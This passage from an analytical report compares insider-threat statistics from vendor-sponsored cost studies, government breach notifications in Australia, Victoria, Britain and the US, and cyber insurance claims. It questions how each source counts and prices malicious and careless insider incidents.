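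Other figures changed after publication. The 2022 edition gives the 2020 cost of a negligent incident as $317,111 instead of $307,111. The costs of the seven activities in the 2020 edition add up to the lower figure, so the higher one is probably a typing error. The higher figure raised the 2020 total from $11.45 million to $11.6 million, and the larger total appears in the chart of past results in DTEX's *2025 Ponemon Insider Threat Report* (2025). The same chart shows $8.3 million for 2018 instead of the $8.76 million that ObserveIT originally announced.

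The 2025 summary may contain another mistake. It puts the annual cost of credential theft at $4.8 million and of malicious insiders at $3.7 million. But the 2026 edition gives the previous year's figures for credential theft as 4.8 incidents at $779,707 each, which comes to $3.7 million. Someone most likely swapped the two labels. If so, the annual cost of malicious insiders fell slightly between the two editions, from $4.8 million to $4.7 million, instead of rising by a quarter.

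None of these errors is large relative to the total, but they are a reason to give little weight to small changes from one edition to the next. The split by type is more stable. Negligence has accounted for 53% to 64% of incidents in every edition since 2018.

### How negligence became as expensive as malice

A malicious incident cost about 2.5 times as much as a negligent one in the 2020 edition, but almost the same in the 2026 edition, because the cost of a negligent incident rose by 143% while that of a malicious one fell by 2%. The number of negligent incidents per organization fell slightly, so the higher cost per incident accounts for all of the growth in the cost of negligence. It also accounts for about 70% of the growth in the overall total.

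Most of the convergence happened in a single step, between the 2020 and 2022 editions. Both editions break down the cost by activity.

| Activity | Negligent, 2020 | Malicious, 2020 | Negligent, 2022 | Malicious, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $21,538 | $21,857 | $34,517 | $34,511 |
| Investigation | $49,441 | $114,524 | $121,511 | $126,545 |
| Escalation | $9,282 | $29,513 | $29,121 | $31,112 |
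| Incident response | $62,877 | $159,398 | $112,345 | $119,711 |
| Containment | $75,903 | $175,962 | $151,311 | $149,814 |
| Follow-up analysis | $21,035 | $19,282 | $23,515 | $26,733 |
| Remediation | $67,036 | $235,223 | $12,611 | $159,636 |
| **Total** | **$307,111** | **$755,760** | **$484,931** | **$648,062** |

In 2020, investigating a malicious insider cost more than twice as much as investigating a negligent one, which makes sense because a malicious insider may hide evidence and the company may need to prepare for court. By 2022, the difference was 4%. The costs of incident response and containment converged in the same way. Leaving out remediation, a malicious incident cost 2.2 times as much as a negligent one in 2020 and only 3% more in 2022.

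The remaining difference in 2022 comes almost entirely from remediation. The remediation cost for negligence strangely fell by 81% in two years, while most other costs of negligence roughly doubled or more. The printed figure, $12,611, may be missing a digit. If the true figure were $112,611, average remediation costs across the three types of incident would have stayed close to their 2020 level instead of falling by a fifth. But the institute's totals use $12,611, so if a digit was dropped, it was dropped before the institute added up the columns.

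A real change in the incidents could have narrowed the gap. The 2022 edition came after two years in which many employees worked from home, and mistakes involving personal devices and cloud services may have become harder to investigate. But that would not easily explain why careless and malicious incidents cost nearly the same in six separate activities. This pattern is more likely if interviewees gave one rough cost for insider incidents in general, or if the institute changed how it divided costs among types. The organizations in the sample also changed. The published figures are not enough to determine which explanation is right, or to conclude that a careless incident now does as much damage as a malicious one.

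Weighted by the number of incidents of each type, the average cost per incident rose 20%, from about $490,000 in 2020 to about $586,000 in 2022. The institute's headline average barely changed, from $644,852 to $645,997. It is a simple average of the three types, as if each were equally common.

### Small companies with very large costs

In the 2026 edition, organizations with fewer than 500 employees spent an average of $8.9 million a year on insider incidents, or more than $17,800 per employee. Organizations with more than 75,000 employees spent an average of $28.4 million, or less than $379 per employee.

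Some difference is reasonable, since a small company divides the cost of an investigation among fewer people. But the figure for small companies is hard to believe. At $100 an hour, $8.9 million would pay for 89,000 hours of work, or about 43 people working full time for a year. The cost also includes software and downtime, but those would have to be extraordinarily expensive to make up the rest.

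DTEX reports that organizations in the 2025 edition spent an average of $2,437 per employee on IT security. At that rate, a company with 500 employees would have a security budget of about $1.2 million. The estimated cost of its insider incidents would be seven times that. This is possible, because lost sales and downtime do not come out of the security budget, but a company losing that much money would surely notice.

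ObserveIT put the average cost of insider incidents for organizations with fewer than 500 employees at $1.80 million in 2018. In the 2020 edition it was $7.68 million, more than four times as high, while the cost for the largest organizations fell. The 2020 edition included only about 30 organizations with fewer than 500 employees, so a few unusual ones could have moved the average. But the cost has stayed at around $8 million or more since then, and chance alone is less likely to produce such a high figure in several samples than in one.

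It is unclear whether organizations with fewer than 500 employees belong in the study. ObserveIT said the 2018 participants had at least 1,000 employees, and DTEX gives the minimum for 2026 as 500. Yet both companies also sponsored editions that include results for organizations with fewer than 500.

The range of costs is also suspiciously narrow. In the 2020 edition, the mean annual cost was $11.45 million and the median was $10.80 million. The highest cost among the 204 organizations was $26.99 million, only 2.4 times the mean. Security losses are usually much more uneven, with many small ones and a few very large ones. The sample included organizations with a few hundred employees and others with more than 75,000, which should have spread the costs out even further.

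The printed line may be partly responsible. People who are unsure of an answer often avoid the ends of a scale, which would raise the estimates for trivial incidents and lower those for very expensive ones. The sample may also have missed the disasters. Either way, the study provides little information about the worst outcomes, which are the most likely to ruin a company.

### IBM's study of data breaches

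The institute's other study, which IBM sponsors, covers breaches by outsiders as well as insiders. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, the average breach at 600 organizations cost $4.44 million. Breaches by malicious insiders cost $4.92 million on average and took 260 days to identify and contain. Breaches caused by insiders' errors cost $3.62 million and took 213 days.

The overall average rose by 12% in the next edition, to $4.99 million. That edition covers breaches at 602 organizations between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). IBM's announcement focuses on attackers' use of AI and gives no separate costs for insiders, so the 2025 figures are still better for comparing the costs of malice and error.

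*IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (Underhill, 2026) attributes 23% of breaches to human error, 22% to IT failures and 55% to malicious attacks. The 55% includes attacks by outsiders, so it is not an insider share. Verizon's figure for errors is lower, at about 8% of breaches, partly because its latest edition includes so many ransomware cases.

At first sight, the institute contradicts itself about malicious insiders. It puts the cost of a malicious incident at about $0.7 million in the insider study and $4.9 million in the IBM study. Most of the gap comes from the kind of event each study counts. An employee who copies a few confidential documents, or deletes some files that colleagues restore the next day, could appear in the insider study. The IBM study requires a substantial loss of data. In the 2026 edition, the breaches ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security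 Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). (That article wrongly gives the overall average as $6 million, which is IBM's figure for AI-enabled breaches.)

Breaches as costly as IBM's average must be rare among the malicious incidents in the insider study. The average organization in that study loses $4.7 million a year to 6.3 malicious incidents, less than IBM's average of $4.92 million for a single breach. At most 15% of the incidents could cost as much as IBM's average, even if the rest cost nothing. If the rest cost $200,000 each, the share would be about 11%.

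The studies also divide up costs differently. In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), detection, escalation and lost business together account for 63% of the cost of a breach. In the 2022 edition of the insider study, lost revenue accounted for only 7%. Customers may leave when they learn that a company has exposed their data, and a breach of thousands of records is hard to keep from them, but many of the incidents in the insider study probably never became known outside the organization.

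Durations differ for a similar reason. The 2026 edition of the insider study gives an average of 67 days to contain an incident. IBM's figure of 260 days for malicious insiders also includes the time before anyone noticed the breach, and a careful thief can go unnoticed for months.

Neither figure covers the largest cases. A breach like the one at Hot Topic, which affected 57 million customers, is hundreds of times too big for the IBM sample, and a single misdirected letter is too small. The $4.92 million is therefore an average for medium-sized breaches by malicious insiders, based on however many of the 600 organizations had one.

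The IBM study gives some reason to doubt that malicious and careless incidents cost the same. Breaches by malicious insiders cost 36% more than breaches caused by insiders' errors, which is close to the gap in the 2022 and 2023 editions of the insider study, before that gap disappeared. The comparison is imperfect because IBM leaves out smaller incidents, where thefts and errors can differ even though both can lead to large breaches.

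### What the sponsors sell

Every sponsor of the insider study has stood to gain from high figures. ObserveIT sold software for detecting insider threats, and its 2018 summary of the study ends with an advertisement for that software. IBM joined ObserveIT as a sponsor in 2020. Proofpoint, which sells similar products, published the 2022 edition, and DTEX has sponsored the study since 2023. The institute says it carried out all phases of the 2020 research itself, but it began with working sessions with the sponsors to agree on what to ask.

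Sponsorship does not mean that anyone invented the results. Some of the institute's errors even work against the sponsors by understating the problem, which someone trying to exaggerate it is unlikely to do. For example, its table of cost increases since 2016 shows monitoring costs rising by 114% by 2022, but they rose from $9,620 to $35,080, an increase of 265%. The institute appears to have divided the increase by the midpoint of the two figures instead of the starting value.

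The sponsors' influence is easier to see in the claims about savings. DTEX's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026), the study's download page, describes the return on insider risk management as "now proven". The evidence is that organizations with an insider risk management program reported preventing an average of seven incidents and avoiding $8.2 million in costs. That is about $1.2 million per prevented incident, well above the $766,000 average for incidents that happened. Nobody can directly count incidents that did not occur, and some of the people estimating them may well have budgets that depend on the program.

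Savings from particular tools have a similar problem. In the 2020 edition, the institute listed how much each of ten tools and activities saved, from $1.9 million for software that blocks data leaks to $3.4 million for software that analyzes users' behavior. A company that used all ten could not save the total of $27.1 million, which is more than twice the average annual cost of all insider incidents. Companies that buy one security tool often buy several and may differ in other ways too, so comparing a tool's users with non-users also counts the effects of the other tools and any other differences.

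The same applies to speed. DTEX reports annual costs of $14.2 million when organizations contain incidents within 30 days and $21.9 million when they take more than 90, and concludes that faster containment "dramatically lowers incident costs". Acting quickly probably does help, but complicated incidents both cost more and take longer to contain than simple ones, so the costs would differ even if speed had no effect.

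The study's results can support opposite conclusions. DTEX's chief executive saw "real and meaningful progress" at organizations with thorough insider risk programs. The institute's founder wrote in *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) that organizations are not making progress in reducing the cost and frequency of insider threats. Spending on insider risk rose from 8.2% of IT security budgets in 2023 to about 19% in 2025, and the average cost of insider incidents rose by 20% over the same two years.

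Some of that spending may have raised the measured cost. Technology accounted for 30% of the cost of insider incidents in the 2026 edition, or nearly $6 million a year per organization. The institute includes license fees and a share of the purchase price of the technology that companies use to respond to incidents. A company that bought more of this technology could therefore report a higher cost of insider incidents even if its employees behaved as before.

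IBM has a comparable interest in the breach study. It reports that organizations using AI and automation extensively in security saved an average of $1.93 million per breach, and the same page promotes IBM's security products. Organizations that can afford such tools may also have larger security teams and better records, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of the tools.

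### The case against cost surveys, and for them

Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley wrote the best-known critique of such figures, *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). It mainly concerns surveys that ask a sample of people how much they have lost to cybercrime and then extrapolate to a whole country. Their first objection is that a few victims suffer most of the losses, so the average depends on how many of them the sample includes.

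Florêncio and Herley also object that nobody verifies the answers. If a survey of 1,000 people stands for a population of 200 million, each respondent represents 200,000 people, so one claimed loss of $50,000, true or false, adds $10 billion to the national estimate. They found signs that one or two answers supplied most of the total in some published surveys.

Errors in such answers also do not cancel out, because a respondent cannot report a loss below zero but can overstate one without limit. Someone who forgets a $10,000 loss lowers the total by $10,000, while someone who mistakenly adds a zero to it raises the total by $90,000.

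Part of this critique does not apply to the institute's insider study. In the 2020 edition, the organization with the highest costs accounted for only about 1% of the combined cost, so no single answer dominated the average. The institute also publishes averages for affected organizations and does not extrapolate them to a national total. Readers would make that mistake if they multiplied $19.5 million by the number of companies in a country.

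Other parts of the critique apply fully. Nobody checks the estimates, and the institute did not test whether companies that refused to take part had different costs. The study recorded no very large losses. This protects the average from outliers, but it also suggests that the study misses the events that Florêncio and Herley expected to cause most of the damage. Without those events, the average may be too low, while the selection of affected companies and the allocation of fixed costs push it up. The published figures provide no good way to tell how far these errors offset each other.

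The best argument for the institute's approach is that much of an incident's cost never appears in any account. Suppose ten technicians spend two weeks investigating a colleague who copied a customer database. At $75 an hour, their 800 hours are worth $60,000. The company receives no invoice and its payroll doesn't change, but it loses the work they would otherwise have done. In the 2020 edition, interviewees attributed 58% of containment costs and 67% of escalation costs to time and effort of this kind.

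Accountants would miss most of that cost, and so would insurers, who mainly record what a policy covers. Interviewing the people who did the work is a sensible way to find it. Confidentiality also helps, because managers who would never publish the cost of an embarrassing incident may disclose it anonymously.

Staff time is still easy to overstate. A company pays its investigators whether or not an incident occurs, and if they would have spent those two weeks on routine checks, the loss is smaller than their wages. Interviewees would need to estimate both the hours and the value of the work left undone, and four weeks of recollection marked on a line is a weak basis for either. A company would get a more reliable figure for its own incidents by logging staff hours for each of the institute's seven activities, and could separate fixed monitoring costs from the costs that each incident added.

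## Official breach notifications and national business surveys

Australian organizations report about six data breaches caused by human error for every one caused by a rogue employee. In Britain, 1% of businesses, and 6% of large ones, know of staff who accessed files or networks without authorization in the past year. The Australian figure comes from legally required notifications, and the British one from a survey that included businesses with no incidents. Governments don't sell security software, so their figures avoid one concern about the cost studies. However, the notifications cover only personal data, and the British survey has no category for the most common mistake, sending an email to the wrong person.

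### What Australian organizations have to report

Since 2018, businesses and federal agencies covered by Australia's Privacy Act have had to report serious data breaches to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator. The OAIC's *Notifiable data breaches report July to December 2024* (2025) lists three conditions for a reportable breach. An organization must have lost personal information, or someone must have accessed or disclosed it without authorization. The breach must be likely to cause serious harm to at least one person. The organization must also have been unable to remove that risk afterward.

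Each condition excludes some insider incidents. An engineer who takes a product design to a rival has exposed no personal information, and neither has an administrator who wipes a test server in anger. A clerk who emails a customer's phone number to the wrong supplier is unlikely to cause serious harm. If the clerk sends a medical file instead, and the recipient deletes it unread, the employer has probably dealt with the risk and need not report the mistake. Mistakes that nobody notices also go unreported.

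Deliberate acts are more likely than errors to cause serious harm, which raises their share of the notifications, but they are also harder to notice, which lowers it. The recorded ratio of errors to malicious acts could therefore be too high or too low.

Organizations are also the first to judge whether harm is likely, and some seem to report when in doubt. New Zealand's privacy regulator received 1,093 notifications in the year to June 2025, of which only 591 counted as serious, according to *Data Breach Notifications Hit Record Highs*, an article in the Australian trade publication IDM.

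### Errors and rogue employees in Australia

Australian organizations sent the OAIC 670 breach notifications between July and December 2025. IDM reports that human error caused 194 of the breaches and rogue employees or other insider threats caused 34, a ratio of 5.7 to 1. In the same months of 2024, the OAIC counted 170 breaches caused by human error and 27 caused by rogue insiders, a ratio of 6.3 to 1.

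The ratio is imprecise because there are so few rogue insiders. Chance alone could put the 2025 ratio anywhere between about 4 and 8, and could easily explain the rise from 27 cases to 34. It is safer to conclude that errors outnumber malicious acts several times over among breaches serious enough to report.

The OAIC defines human error as an unintended action that directly results in a breach, and a rogue employee as one who attacks "against the interests of their employer or other entity". Convenience misuse fits neither definition well, because it is deliberate but not directed against the employer. The OAIC assigns each breach to its most likely cause, so it must still put such cases in one of its categories, but many probably never reach the serious harm threshold for notification.

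This may explain an apparent disagreement with Verizon, whose latest dataset has only 2.3 error breaches for every misuse breach. Excluding misuse for convenience raises Verizon's ratio to about 5.7, the same as Australia's. The exact match is a coincidence, since both numbers are rough and the organizations differ, but the adjustment still suggests that much of the variation between published ratios comes from how each source classifies people who break rules to get their work done.

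Stolen logins affect the total even more. In the second half of 2024, the OAIC counted 84 breaches in which outsiders got a working login by phishing, 16 in which they guessed passwords by brute force, and 51 in which they got the login by unknown means. Errors and rogue insiders caused 33% of that period's 595 notifications. Including these 151 breaches, as the Ponemon Institute's insider study counts stolen logins, would raise the insider share to 58%.

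Ponemon's organizations report slightly more malicious insider incidents than credential thefts, while in Australian breach notifications, credential thefts outnumber malicious insider incidents by more than five to one. Perhaps Australian employers miss most malicious acts or find that they cause no serious harm to individuals. Ponemon's interviewees may also call some conduct "malicious" that a regulator would consider minor.

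### Stable errors and a falling share

According to Bright Law's *Privacy Notifiable Data Breach dashboard*, a law firm's summary, human error caused 193 of the 532 notifications in the first half of 2025 and 194 of the 670 in the second half. Its share fell from 36% to 29% because notifications of breaches with other causes increased.

(Bright Law gives the share for the first half as 37%. The OAIC leaves breaches of unknown cause out of its percentages, which makes the remaining shares slightly larger.)

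The OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025* reports 1,205 notifications that year, up 8% from 2024. Malicious or criminal activity, nearly all of it by outsiders, accounted for 716 of them. In October 2026, the OAIC (2026) announced that the numbers of notifications and large-scale breaches had continued to rise.

### The number of people affected

Insiders account for a far smaller share of the people affected by breaches than of the notifications. The table uses the OAIC's figures for the second half of 2024. The totals in the last column are the number of notifications multiplied by the mean, so they are approximate.

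| Cause | Notifications | Median people affected | Mean people affected | Total people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to the wrong recipient | 71 | 1 | 17 | about 1,200 |
| Unintended release or publication | 39 | 1 | 211 | about 8,200 |
| Group email that reveals all addresses | 13 | 47 | 244 | about 3,200 |
| **All human error** | **170** | **1** | **79** | **about 13,400** |
| **Rogue employee or insider threat** | **27** | **18** | **416** | **about 11,200** |
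| **Cyber incident** | **247** | **182** | **15,357** | **about 3.8 million** |

Errors and rogue insiders caused a third of the notifications but accounted for less than 1% of the people affected. Most of the other people affected were victims of cyber incidents, the OAIC's term for attacks on computer systems such as ransomware and hacking.

The typical error exposes one person's information to one unintended recipient. Misdirected emails make up 42% of the error notifications but only about 9% of the people affected by errors. Unintended release, such as putting a confidential document on a public website, accounts for about 60% of those people, because anyone may see the document and it may list many names. Sparke Helmore's *OAIC's Notifiable Data Breaches statistic dashboard*, a summary by another law firm, reports that misdirected emails made up 44% of errors in the first half of 2025,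 unintended release 22%, and group emails that revealed recipients' addresses 9%. Each share was within two percentage points of its figure for the previous six months.

Errors were 6.3 times as common as malicious acts but affected only about 1.2 times as many people in total. On average, a malicious act affected five times as many people as an error. This makes sense because a malicious insider can choose which data to take, while a clerk who mistypes an address exposes only what was attached. But with only 27 cases, one or two large thefts could account for much of the difference.

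The number of people affected is also a poor measure of harm. Giving a patient's address to a violent relative and sending a pay slip to the wrong colleague by mistake can each count as a breach affecting one person. The estimates also came from employers, who may not know how many records a departing salesperson copied.

### A lower threshold in Victoria

The state of Victoria runs a separate, voluntary scheme for its public bodies, which collects reports of much smaller incidents. The third condition of the national law does not apply, so the scheme includes a misdirected email with sensitive personal details even if the recipient deleted it at once. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Incident Insights Report* (2026) covers 529 notifications from July to December 2025, the same six months as the latest Australian count of rogue insiders.

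Internal staff were involved in 464 of the 529 incidents, or 88%. Of all the incidents, 421 were accidents and 35 were deliberate. Staff committed almost half of the deliberate acts, or about 17. The exact number of staff errors is unclear because some accidents involved only contractors or other outsiders, but staff made between 21 and 25 errors for each deliberate act they committed. The national ratio for the same months was 5.7.

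| | Australia, national law | Victoria, voluntary scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications, July to December 2025 | 670 | 529 |
| Incidents involving insiders | 34% | 88% |
| Errors per deliberate insider act | 5.7 | 21 to 25 |

The lower threshold probably explains much of the gap. Mail errors, on paper or by email, made up 68% of the Victorian incidents. Others involved visitor slips that fell out of a rubbish truck, papers left on the roof of a car, and infringement notices printed double-sided, so that some people received other people's fines. Few of these would be likely to cause serious harm. If most small incidents are accidents, a regulator that also collects reports of smaller incidents will record a lower share of deliberate ones.

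The Victorian scheme also differs in covering only public bodies, which send a lot of mail and attract fewer ransomware gangs than the national economy as a whole. Victoria Police reports its figures once a year, so this half-year count excludes them. Police officers can look up almost anyone, so including the police figures could add a good number of deliberate acts.

Even the 17 deliberate acts were not all malicious. OVIC's examples include a staff member who opened clients' records without a work reason, which is plainly misuse, and another who broke the rules for convenience by putting confidential information into ChatGPT to help write a report. Fewer than 17 staff therefore meant harm, perhaps far fewer.

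Totals also rise and fall sharply when organizations change what they report. Incidents involving health information rose from 43 in the first half of 2025 to 199 in the second. OVIC attributes the rise to organizations starting to record this type of information on the form, not to more incidents involving health data. Over the same period, incidents caused by system or process failures fell from 191 to 73, mostly because one utility, Greater Western Water, stopped sending monthly reports about problems with its new billing system. That software upgrade had caused most of the failures in the statewide figures.

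The Victorian form also covers damage other than leaks, which the national law largely leaves out. Organizations reported that 128 incidents harmed the accuracy of information and 31 harmed its availability, for example when someone accidentally deleted emails. But 97% of incidents involved a loss of confidentiality, which may mean that staff still think of incidents as leaks and take a deleted folder to the help desk instead of reporting it as an incident.

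### Insider breaches in British schools

British law sets a lower threshold for reporting breaches than Australia's national scheme. An organization must tell the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, about a breach of personal data unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The ICO used these reports to study 215 breaches that it attributed to insider attacks in schools and other educational settings between January 2022 and August 2024. According to Schools Week's *Pupils behind more than half of 'insider' school cyber attacks* (2025), students caused 57% of them.

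Students meet the usual definition of an insider because their school has given them access to its network. But schools do not select students for trustworthiness or pay them to look after data, so a teenager who gets into a teacher's account is weak evidence of how employees behave. Excluding students leaves about 92 breaches, or roughly three a month.

Britain has around 30,000 schools, so three insider attacks a month, not counting those by pupils, would mean about one a year for every thousand schools. That is implausibly low as a measure of how often school staff misuse data. Many schools have nobody assigned to read access logs, and a head teacher who learns that a colleague has been looking at pupils' files may handle it as a disciplinary matter. The ICO selected only insider cases, so the study also can't show what share of all school breaches insiders cause. It is mainly useful as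 a reminder that insiders can include people no employer has vetted, such as pupils.

### American filings with no known cause

In the United States, companies may have to report one breach to many authorities, because each state has its own notification law and the federal health department has separate rules. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that compiles these reports, counted 5,429 filings for the first half of 2026 in its *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report*, but they described only 1,969 breaches. Counting filings would therefore overstate the number of breaches by a factor of 2.8 and give extra weight to large attacks on national companies, which have customers in every state. The OAIC avoids this problem by counting multiple reports of the same incident as one.

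The cause of one in three American breaches can't be determined from the public record, so any estimate of the insider share is very loose. For example, if insiders caused 10% of the breaches with a known cause, their share of all breaches could range from about 7% (if they caused none of the others) to 40% (if they caused all of them). Neither extreme is likely, but the unexplained breaches may not resemble the rest, because embarrassed companies have reason to be vague about a dishonest employee.

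Counts of people affected are no more reliable. The American breaches affected at least 343 million people, and nearly 80% of that total came from one breach at Instructure, the company behind the Canvas learning platform. A breach that large determines which cause appears to do the most damage in a given half-year.

The federal health department's public list is also biased because it includes only breaches that affect 500 or more people. In Australia, the median error affects one person and the mean is 79, so a similar cutoff there would remove nearly all of the errors while keeping most ransomware attacks. An American hospital can send hundreds of letters to the wrong patients, one at a time, without any of these errors appearing on the list. The list is reasonable evidence of what causes large breaches, but it provides little evidence of whether hacking or unauthorized access is more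 common overall.

### Britain's survey of businesses

These notifications cannot show how common insider incidents are, because an organization without a breach does not file one. The UK government's yearly survey comes closer because it includes businesses and charities whether or not they have had an incident. The latest edition, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), covers 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities, which the research firm Ipsos surveyed between August and December 2025.

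One of its categories is "unauthorised accessing of files/networks by staff, even if accidental". The table shows how many organizations reported this in the previous 12 months, as well as how many reported similar access by outsiders and how many reported any breach or attack.

| | Unauthorized access by staff | Unauthorized access by outsiders | Any breach or attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All businesses | 1% | 1% | 43% |
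| Medium businesses | 3% | – | 65% |
| Large businesses | 6% | 3% | 69% |
| All charities | 1% | under 0.5% | 28% |
| High-income charities | 4% | 1% | 57% |

DSIT estimates that the 43% represents 612,000 businesses, which implies a population of about 1.4 million. The 1% with unauthorized access by staff would then be about 14,000 businesses a year. Rounding makes this very uncertain, because a figure printed as 1% could be from 0.5% to 1.5%, or 7,000 to 21,000 businesses.

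The result for large businesses is also uncertain. Only 155 took part, so 6% is about nine businesses, and the margin of error is roughly four percentage points either way. We can be fairly confident that large businesses report the problem more often than businesses in general, but we cannot say how much more often.

Phishing accounts for most of the last column. The survey counts attempted attacks as well as successful ones, and 38% of businesses reported phishing, which includes merely receiving fraudulent emails. Only 19% of the affected businesses, or about 8% of all businesses, suffered a negative outcome such as stolen money or lost files. Comparing the 1% for staff with the 43% for all attacks would therefore make insiders look less important than they are, because most of the 43% is attacks that failed.

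Among large businesses, 6% reported that staff had accessed files or networks without authorization, while 3% reported the same of outsiders. The sample included so few large businesses that the difference could be due to chance, but these figures do not suggest that outsiders get into large companies' files more often than employees do. Hackers who use malware or take over an account may be counted in other categories, so the 3% is not a full count of intrusions.

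### What the survey question leaves out

In practice, the British question covers only a small part of insider malice and error, despite the phrase "even if accidental", because it concerns unauthorized access. An employee who emails a payroll file to a stranger has not accessed anything without authorization if the job allowed them to open the file. The same is true of a sales manager who copies a customer list that the job requires, or a planner who forwards documents to a private account. Half of the human errors in the OAIC's report for late 2024 involved sending information to the wrong recipient, and none of these would clearly belong in the British category.

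Respondents could put such events under "other types" of breach, which 2% of all businesses and 7% of large ones selected. If all of these were insider incidents at businesses that had not already reported unauthorized access by staff, the share reporting insider incidents would rise to 3% of all businesses and 13% of large ones. Both figures are high estimates, because "other types" surely includes attacks by outsiders.

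DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* warns that organizations can report only the breaches they know about. Just 30% of businesses monitor what users do on their systems, so in most of the others an employee who opens a colleague's personnel file will be caught only by accident. A company of five people may have no rule about who can open which files. The survey's figure is best read as a minimum for one kind of insider incident, and the true incidence of all kinds must be higher.

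At least a third of organizations in the U.S. State of Cybercrime Survey reported an insider incident, probably because the survey asked a broader question of a different group of respondents.

### A typical cost of zero

DSIT asked affected businesses to estimate the cost of their most disruptive breach or attack of the year, including staff time and longer-term losses. The median was £0. The middle half of the answers ran from £0 to £200, and 5% of businesses put the cost at £4,000 or more. Among medium and large businesses, the median was £30, and 5% put the cost at £10,000 or more.

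These figures can't be used to estimate the cost of insider incidents, because too few businesses reported one as their most disruptive event. Of the 970 businesses that answered, fewer than five (under 0.5%) named unauthorized access by staff, while 69% named phishing. Deleting a suspicious email costs a company almost nothing, and 72% of businesses needed no time to recover.

DSIT's technical report acknowledges that the survey's cost figures are unaudited estimates. They are far below the Ponemon Institute's figure of $747,000 for a negligent incident, mainly because DSIT asks a cross-section of businesses about whatever incidents they had. DSIT no longer publishes the mean cost because a few very large losses dominate it and publishing it could reveal which company suffered them.

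DSIT accepts that a survey of this size cannot measure very expensive incidents well. A typical cost of £0 would be little help to a business judging whether it could survive an attack by a rogue administrator.

### From 1% of businesses to 25 incidents a year

The Ponemon Institute's average of 25 insider incidents per organization per year seems impossible to reconcile with a survey in which 99% of businesses report none. About five of the 25 are credential thefts by outsiders, but excluding them still leaves an average of about 20.

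Selection cannot be the only reason for the gap. Ponemon studied only organizations that had incidents, so its average excludes businesses that had none. If 1% of businesses had 20 incidents each and the other 99% had none, a study of affected businesses would correctly find an average of 20, while the average for all businesses would be 0.2. But for selection to explain the entire gap, almost every British business would have to go a whole year without a misdirected email.

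Company size also matters, because most British businesses have fewer than ten employees and Ponemon's participants are much larger, but it explains only part of the gap. If Ponemon's average organization has 10,000 employees, 20 incidents a year is one for every 500 people. At that rate, a British company with 1,000 employees would expect two a year, and if incidents occurred independently, about 86% of such companies would have at least one. Only 6% of large British businesses reported unauthorized access by staff. The 86% would be lower if incidents clustered in a few careless companies, but it would be unlikely to fall to 6%.

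Much of the remaining gap must come from differing definitions. Ponemon counts lapses such as uninstalled updates, which DSIT's category excludes, and a company of any size that looked for such lapses could find 20 in a year. The gap is also wider because Ponemon questioned about 25 people at each organization, and more people remember more incidents.

The Australian notifications offer a separate check on Ponemon's average of 6.3 malicious incidents per organization per year. At that rate, 11 organizations would have about 35 incidents in six months. All the businesses and agencies under Australia's scheme together reported 34 breaches by rogue insiders in the same length of time. Undetected and unreported thefts could explain a large difference, but probably not one this large. Most of what Ponemon's interviewees call malicious must either involve no personal data or do too little harm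 to individuals for the law to require a report.

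## Losses recorded in insurance claims and public records

NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025) covers 10,402 cyber insurance claims for incidents between 2020 and 2024. At smaller companies, claims involving malicious employees averaged $71,000, about as much as the $84,000 average for careless ones. At large companies, the malicious claims cost 25 times as much, but there were only three of them. Claims are firmer evidence than managers' cost estimates in interviews, because insurers normally want invoices before they pay. However, claims include only losses that a policy covers and the client chooses to report, so they probably miss much of what dishonest employees take.

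### How NetDiligence collects claims

NetDiligence, an American company that sells insurers and their clients tools for handling cyber incidents, publishes a yearly study of insurance claims. For the 2025 edition, it invited 67 organizations in the United States, Canada and Britain to submit claims, and 16 did. It combined their 4,108 new and updated claims with those from earlier editions. Nearly 98% of the claims come from American organizations. NetDiligence calls this a convenience sample and makes no statements about statistical significance. It has since released another edition (NetDiligence, 2026).

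Each claim has one of 25 causes, including "staff mistake" and "rogue employee", which means a malicious current or former staff member. The cost of a claim includes the self-insured retention, which is the amount the company pays before the insurer pays anything. Some insurers also estimate costs that the policy excluded.

The study leaves out the costs of in-house investigations and lost customers, which make up much of the Ponemon Institute's interview-based estimates. It also includes claims that are still open, about 11% of the total, on which insurers will probably pay more. NetDiligence therefore advises readers to treat the study's cost figures as lower bounds.

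### Malice and error by company size

NetDiligence separates companies with less than $2 billion in annual revenue from larger ones. The table covers claims that cost at least $1,000.

| Cause | Smaller companies, claims | Mean cost | Largest claim | Large companies, claims | Mean cost | Largest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff mistake | 74 | $84,000 | $1.1 million | 18 | $284,000 | $5.0 million |
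| Rogue employee | 38 | $71,000 | $403,000 | 3 | $7.1 million | $13.2 million |
| Ransomware | 2,571 | $631,000 | $108 million | 104 | $21.1 million | $503.5 million |

Staff mistakes and rogue employees together account for 133 (1.5%) of the 9,171 claims in the cost analysis and less than 1% of the total cost. Ransomware accounts for 29% of the claims and almost 80% of the cost.

At smaller companies, the difference between average losses from mistakes and from malice is too small to be meaningful. Removing the single $1.1 million mistake would lower the average for mistakes to about $70,000. Adding related causes, such as programming errors, mishandled paper records and lost or stolen laptops, gives an average of about $81,000 across 111 claims, which barely changes the result.

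NetDiligence does not publish medians, but its other figures allow rough estimates for large companies. The three rogue-employee claims total $21.3 million. The smallest was $55,000 and the largest $13.2 million, so the median was about $8 million. That is almost certainly the $8.1 million rogue-employee claim in NetDiligence's list of Canadian cases. The median claim for mistakes at large companies was at most $19,000, so the median rogue-employee claim cost more than 400 times as much.

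Of the 21 insider claims at large companies, the three most expensive were two malicious acts and one mistake. Three claims are too few for that ratio to reliably predict the next case. If cost had nothing to do with motive, at least two of the top three would be malicious only about 4% of the time, which is some evidence that malicious acts do cost more. But large companies may also handle small thefts quietly and tell their insurer only about those too expensive to absorb, while privacy laws push them to report small mistakes.

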